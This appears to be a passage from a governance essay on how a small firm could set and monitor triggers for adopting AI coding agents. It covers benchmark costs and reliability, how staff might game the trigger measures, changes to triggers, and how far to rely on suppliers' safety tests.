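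Computing is a small part of the cost compared with staff time. In *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), a test in which models build whole web applications, a run with the open model Kimi-K2.5 cost $0.88 and one with GLM-5 cost $40.27. At those prices, ten tasks a month would cost between about $110 and $4,800 a year. To confirm that the tasks take four hours each, a skilled person would have to work through all 50, which would take 200 hours. The firm could use a public benchmark instead, but models may have seen the answers in training.

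A public benchmark can also set off a trigger too early. *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* (2026) notes that by April 2026 the open model MiniMax M2.5 reported 80.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, within one point of the best closed model. Yet on *Vibe Code Bench*, leading open models of the same period successfully built only about 15 to 24 percent of the applications, while the best closed model built 62 percent. If the firm had treated 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified as a sign that agents could run whole projects, it would probably have acted too soon.

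*React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* also supports testing models on work that resembles what the firm is worried about. It had five open coding models build an app and found that benchmark rankings predicted the results poorly. Because it used only one task, it is weak evidence about which benchmark to trust.

### Keeping the measures honest

Developers who want to use a new model as soon as it appears have a reason to keep it below the trigger, and they could do so by testing it with poor tools or too little time. This need not be deliberate, since people tend not to work hard to raise a score they want to stay low. The head of security should therefore set the tools, time limit and computing budget in advance, and someone who does not need the new model should run the test.

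The development-process trigger is even easier to game. If engineers combine every three changes into one, 36 changes a week become 12, but reviewers have just as much to read. The quality manager could guard against this by also tracking the size of the changes and rechecking a random sample. Keeping the weekly count out of staff targets and bonuses would also help.

Owners have reasons to relax a trigger, especially after a few false alarms. The firm could let them tighten a trigger at any time but loosen it only on the review date, with written reasons. In METR's template, a committee approves every change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the developer publishes a log of the changes.

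The template also gives staff an anonymous way to report breaches. In a firm of 60, colleagues could probably guess who had made a report, so an outside contact, such as a board member or the firm's lawyer, would be safer. A report should not automatically make the team involved miss its deadline, or people will stop reporting small incidents.

Incentives can also support a trigger. Painter has seen companies hire more security and safety staff after making an if-then commitment. He thinks they do so because their leaders realise that missing safeguards could later delay their products. The same could happen at the invented firm, where managers who know that a shortage of reviewers will stop new agent projects have a commercial reason to train reviewers early.

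### Relying on a supplier's tests

A firm of this size cannot repeat the tests that OpenAI or Anthropic runs on a new model, and usually has no need to. A supplier's results are a reasonable starting point if the firm uses the same version of the model with similar tools and the supplier's safeguards switched on. Each difference makes the results less useful. Fine-tuning changes the weights and can weaken a model's refusals even if the firm did not intend it to, so the firm should treat a fine-tuned model as a new one.

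The supplier also has an interest in the results. Many published benchmark scores, including Alibaba's comparisons and the figures in *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200*, come from the companies that made the models. Inflated scores would make the firm cautious too early, which is the less serious mistake. Safety test results are more worrying, because a supplier gains by making its model look harmless. The firm can ask which version the supplier tested, with what tools, and whether anyone outside the company checked the results. If the supplier will not answer, the firm should rely on its own ten tasks.

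Models change too often for the firm to keep up with all of them. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, reported a new Google model on 18 November 2026 and one from Thinking Machines two days later. The firm only has to test the models it adopts, if it can choose when to adopt them. When a model runs on the supplier's computers, the contract may determine whether the firm has that choice. If the supplier can retire a version with a month's notice and the firm needs two months to test the replacement, the firm should keep a second, tested model ready.

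An open model avoids this problem, because the firm holds the weights and nobody else can change them. But no supplier watches for misuse, so the firm has to do its own monitoring.
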